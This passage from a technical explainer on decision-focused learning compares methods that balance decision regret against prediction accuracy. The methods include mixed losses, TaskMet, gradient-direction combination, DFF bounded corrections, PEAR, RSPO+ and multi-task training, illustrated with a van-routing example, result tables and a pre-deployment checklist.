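where α is a positive number that the user chooses. For two routes that really take 10 and 12 minutes, regret alone is zero for every prediction whose first number is smaller. Once the loss includes squared error, only (10, 12) has a loss of zero, however small α is. With α = 0.00001, the prediction (100, 200) has a loss of 0.43, and (−500, 900) has a loss of about 10.5.

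The prediction (11.5, 11), which sends the van along the slower route, has a loss of 2. Even with this tiny weight, (−500, 900) therefore has a higher loss than a prediction that leads to the wrong route. This does no harm when the predictor can output (10, 12), but a misspecified model may be unable to produce both accurate predictions and the right decision.

In practice, the regret term has to be a smoothed version of regret or a surrogate such as SPO+, because with exact regret, gradient descent would follow only the squared error, whatever the value of α.

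### What a larger weight costs

In the first section's example, a fixed route costs 1, an uncertain route costs x² on average, and the predictor is a straight line. With a very small α, the best line is 7.23x − 6.23, the most accurate of those with zero expected regret. As α grows, the best line moves toward the least-squares line, and the van switches routes at the wrong value of x.

| α | Switching point | Expected regret | Mean squared error |
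|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.07 | 0.001 | 26.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.012 | 23.5 |
| Very large | 1.46 | 0.030 | 22.8 |

The first improvement in accuracy adds little regret, because near the correct switching point, regret grows with the square of the shift in that point, while squared error falls roughly in proportion to the shift. At α = 0.001, the line has lost a quarter of its avoidable squared error, and its regret is only 2% of that of least squares.

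But the value of α alone doesn't show whether the weight is small. If the dispatcher records times in seconds instead of minutes, regret becomes 60 times as large and squared error 3,600 times as large, so the same α gives squared error 60 times as much weight relative to regret.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMet*, name the need to tune this weight as one weakness of mixed losses. The other is that the model may still overfit to the decision problem used in training. Their method uses the decision loss only to learn which prediction errors matter. The predictor itself minimizes

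(ĉ − c)ᵀ Λ(x) (ĉ − c)

where Λ(x) is a matrix of weights that depends on the features. Training alternates between fitting the predictor under the current weights and adjusting the weights to improve the decisions. If every error has some weight, a flexible enough model still learns the true average costs.

A misspecified model can still be far off where the weights are low. In the straight-line example, putting nearly all the weight on cases around x = 1 would give the line 2x − 1, which is tangent to the cost curve there. A model using this line would switch routes in the right place and be accurate nearby, but at x = 8 it would predict a cost of 15 when the true average is 64.

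Some similar methods are older or simpler. *Directed Time Series Regression for Control* (2012) fits one set of coefficients by least squares and another by decision quality, then averages them with a weight chosen by cross-validation. It credits the approach to 2009 work by Kao and colleagues. *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret* (2022) trains an ordinary model, then fits a second one that weights each record by the first model's regret. Because many records have zero regret and therefore no weight, it recommends mixing some ordinary squared error into the loss.

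### Combining directions instead of losses

Adding two losses also adds their gradients, and the longer gradient can drown out the other. Jeon and colleagues, who found that the prediction gradient was often far longer and pointed in a conflicting direction, therefore combine the directions. They shrink or stretch each gradient to length 1, giving u_pred and u_dec, and step against

g = m × (a·u_pred + u_dec) / ‖a·u_pred + u_dec‖

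where m is the geometric mean of the two original lengths and a sets the influence of the prediction loss.

Suppose the prediction gradient is (100, 0) and the decision gradient is (−0.5, 0.87). Their sum is (99.5, 0.87), and a small step against it lowers the prediction loss but raises the decision loss. With a = 1, the combined direction is (0.5, 0.87), halfway between the two gradients. A small enough step against it lowers both losses.

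One version keeps a at 1 throughout. The other reduces it with the number of passes through the data, t:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(t − 50))

The value of a falls abruptly from 0.99 at pass 45 to 0.01 at pass 55. From then on, training depends almost entirely on the decision loss.

The table shows average regret over ten runs, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. The fixed-mixture column shows the result for the best of five weightings on each task.

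| Task | Accuracy | Decision loss | Best fixed mixture | Guided, constant a | Guided, falling a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Knapsack, varied weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| Advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Advertising, 500 fake targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.504 |

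The guided method had the lowest regret on four of the five tasks, although several of its leads over the best fixed mixture are smaller than the reported uncertainty. Its practical advantage is that it needed no tuning for each task, whereas the best share for the decision loss in a fixed mixture ranged from 1% on the portfolio task to 99% on the harder advertising task. Reducing *a* made almost no difference.

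The comparison reports only regret, so these results are evidence of better and steadier decisions but not of accurate predictions. Jeon and colleagues prove that the version with constant a approaches a point where no small change improves both losses, but such a point can still have high regret. Training also stops wherever the decision loss is perfectly flat, because the decision gradient there has length zero, which makes m zero. An ordinary mixed loss would keep reducing the squared error there.

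### Correcting an existing model within a limit

A mixed loss discourages large errors on the training records but doesn't limit them on new cases. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, impose a limit directly. They keep an existing predictor unchanged and train a small network to multiply each of its predictions by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The factor is

(1 − ε) + 2ε·σ(h(x))

where h(x) is the network's raw output and σ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The limit therefore holds for every input, however little training data there is.

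If the existing model predicts (11.5, 11) and ε is 0.05, the correction can change this to (10.9, 11.6), which sends the van along the faster route. It can't repair a prediction of (15, 10), because the first number would still be at least 14.25. It also can't make a positive travel time negative if ε is below 1.

Two bounds follow. Each prediction moves by at most a fraction ε of its size, so the whole list ĉ moves by at most ε‖ĉ‖. With d predicted quantities, the root-mean-square error can therefore rise by at most

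ε‖ĉ‖ / √d

and the cosine of the angle between the old and new predictions is at least √(1 − ε²). For (11.5, 11) and ε = 0.05, the error can grow by at most 0.56 minutes and the direction can turn by at most 2.9 degrees. The bounds are much looser at ε = 0.5, the value in the synthetic tests below, where the direction can turn by 30 degrees. Both bounds compare the corrected predictions with the original ones, so they offer little comfort if the original model was poor.

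Because training changes only the correction, the original predictor doesn't need a gradient and can be a set of decision trees or a simulator. Yang and colleagues trained the correction with SPO+ on synthetic problems and on 102 days of data from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, where the task was to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The table shows regret in percent, followed by mean squared error.

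| Task | Original model | SPO+ network | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow, dataset 1 | 4.49 / 0.303 | 4.63 / 1.92 | 4.39 / 0.311 |
| Network flow, dataset 2 | 4.88 / 0.323 | 9.43 / 1.80 | 4.81 / 0.326 |
| Portfolio, dataset 1 | 16.08 / 0.318 | 14.74 / 0.498 | 15.97 / 0.336 |
| Portfolio, dataset 2 | 15.92 / 0.339 | 23.55 / 0.708 | 15.91 / 0.341 |
| Subsidies, decision trees | 2.54 / 0.45 | 2.40 / 2.04 | 2.39 / 0.49 |
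| Subsidies, simulator | 2.79 / 0.0259 | Not tested | 2.11 / 0.0261 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the DiDi results. With decision trees as the original model, the correction matched the SPO+ network's regret with less than a quarter of the network's squared error. The true subsidy conversion rates formed two groups, which the corrected predictions preserved but the SPO+ network's predictions merged into one. Correcting the simulator cut its regret by 24% and barely changed its error.

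On the synthetic tasks, the correction never lowered regret by more than 0.11 percentage points. Improving the original model helped more. On the first network-flow dataset, training the trees with two-fold cross-validation had already cut regret to 4.49%, from 5.26% with ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues also varied the limit, ε. Regret improved little once ε passed 0.2, while squared error kept rising, so a wider limit would have made the model less accurate for little benefit.

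### Returning part of the discarded error

PEAR, the method of Lee and colleagues, removes the part of the prediction error that can't affect the decision while the active constraints stay the same. For linear problems, it then puts some of that part back, a step called normal injection. If g is the regret gradient and n is the discarded part, the update uses

g + β × (‖g‖ / ‖n‖) × n

with β = 0.1 by default.

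In the earlier two-variable problem, the update for an error of (6, 4) becomes (1.1, −0.9) instead of (1, −1). But the injected part shrinks along with g. If training on this one case continues until the (1, −1) part of the error is gone, the remaining error is (4.9, 4.9), hardly better than the (5, 5) left without injection. The injected corrections can add up when a model trains on many cases, because the cases' regret gradients rarely all vanish together.

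In Lee and colleagues' tests on the most misspecified knapsack task, regret was 0.477% with no injection, 0.406% at β = 0.05, 0.437% at the default and 0.653% at β = 0.5. On the version where a linear model is nearly right, β = 0.5 did no harm. As in the straight-line example, favoring accuracy makes decisions worse only if the model can't be accurate and decide well at the same time. On the shortest-path task, β had no consistent effect.

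### Training with the optimizer used in deployment

Some users accept inaccurate predictions and make the decision less sensitive to them. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, choose the decision z that minimizes

ĉ·z + (γ/2)‖z‖²

The second term favors spreading the decision over several options. Adding it is equivalent to guarding against the worst error of a limited size in ĉ, up to a change in how the user sets γ. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe used the same term only during training, while Tan and colleagues also use it at deployment.

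Tan and colleagues train the predictor through the robust optimizer with a convex surrogate, RSPO+. Training with ordinary SPO+ and adding the robust term afterwards would be simpler, but it would fit the predictor to an optimizer that nobody will use.

In tests on synthetic transportation and portfolio problems, each repeated 20 times, RSPO+ had lower or comparable regret to SPO+ with robustness added later. On the transportation task, its advantage was clearest with few records, many shipping links or a badly misspecified model. The two methods were about equal when the true costs were linear.

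RSPO+ generally achieved this with higher prediction error than SPO+. Tan and colleagues attribute the higher error to training that prioritizes the errors that matter for the decision. Part of it may simply come from predictions that are too large, since they prove that, under certain conditions, the average RSPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts twice the average costs. With noise-free costs of (10, 12), a model that did this perfectly would predict (20, 24) and have the same squared error as one that always predicted zero.

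Doubling the predictions can improve the decision. Suppose a company can split its vans between the two routes and γ is 4. With accurate predictions of (10, 12), it sends only three quarters of the vans along the faster route, for an average regret of half a minute, but with predictions of (20, 24) it sends all of them. Doubling the predictions has the same effect on the decision as halving γ, so training partly cancels the caution that the robust term was meant to provide. If γ is 8, a quarter of the vans take the slower route even with predictions of (20, 24). Tan and colleagues prove more generally that minimizing the surrogate leads to the best decisions if γ stays below a computable threshold, and that above it some regret may remain however much data there is.

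RSPO+ is therefore a remedy for unstable decisions, and anyone who needs travel times from the model will have to get them elsewhere.

### Training on several decision problems

The remedies so far use squared error or a limit to narrow the range of acceptable predictions. Training on more decision problems also narrows it. In the earlier example, a model trained only on trips to the market sent the van to the farm by the slower route. If training also includes trips to the farm, the same predictions have a regret of 5 minutes, so training penalizes them.

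This addresses the failure of learning too narrow a task, but only for the kinds of trips included. It also doesn't determine the scale of the predictions.

In *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, Tang and Khalil (2022) trained one model on several shortest-path and delivery-tour problems that shared a road network. With 100 training records, this model had lower regret than separate models, especially when the method adjusted the weights of the different losses during training. Adding more tasks lowered regret further. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 records, which suggests that the extra tasks mainly reduced overfitting. Using one model also avoids the conflicting travel times that separate models can predict for the same street.

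Tang and Khalil found that adding squared error to SPO+ consistently improved the results. Training for accuracy alone gave lower prediction error but significantly higher regret. They tested the models on new cases of the tasks used in training, so their experiment doesn't measure how well the models would handle a new destination.

### What to check before deployment

None of these methods guarantees both good decisions and accurate predictions, so a user has to test for each failure separately.

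| Check | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Report prediction error beside regret | Predictions that suit the optimizer but mislead anyone else who uses them |
| Score the worst of the tied or nearly tied decisions | A model that hasn't separated good options from bad, such as one that predicts zero for everything |
| Change the constraints and score the decisions again | Errors that never affected a decision in training, as with the road to the farm |
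| Score decisions on outcomes kept out of training | Fitting noise, and savings inflated by the optimizer's curse |
| Train the same model for accuracy and compare | A poor surrogate, a stalled search, or a task where decision training doesn't help |

Prediction error is worth measuring both before and after multiplying all the predictions by the single number that fits best. If the error nearly disappears after this rescaling, the model's predictions have the right proportions but the wrong scale, as might happen with RSPO+. Anyone using the predictions for another purpose would still need the rescaled values.

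For a linear problem, checking for ties takes one more call to the optimizer. This call finds the feasible decision with the highest true cost among those whose predicted cost is within a small margin of the lowest. The margin should be a percentage of the typical predicted cost, because the predictions may have any scale.

Changing the constraints requires no new data if the records include the outcome of every option. The dispatcher can take the travel times from past days, suppose the van had a different destination, and calculate the regret. The most useful changes are those the company might really make, plus a few that reverse or remove common choices.

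The held-out outcomes should not be used to choose α, ε, β or γ, because that would reintroduce the optimizer's curse. For decisions like refugee placement, checking against held-out outcomes requires a trial or a careful reweighting of past outcomes.

The accuracy-trained model should use the same data and kind of predictor as the decision-trained model, and a more flexible predictor is also worth trying. On Yang and colleagues' first portfolio dataset, a neural network trained with SPO+ had a regret of 14.74%, lower than any tree-based model's. The same network trained for accuracy had a lower regret, 14.46%, and little more than half the squared error.
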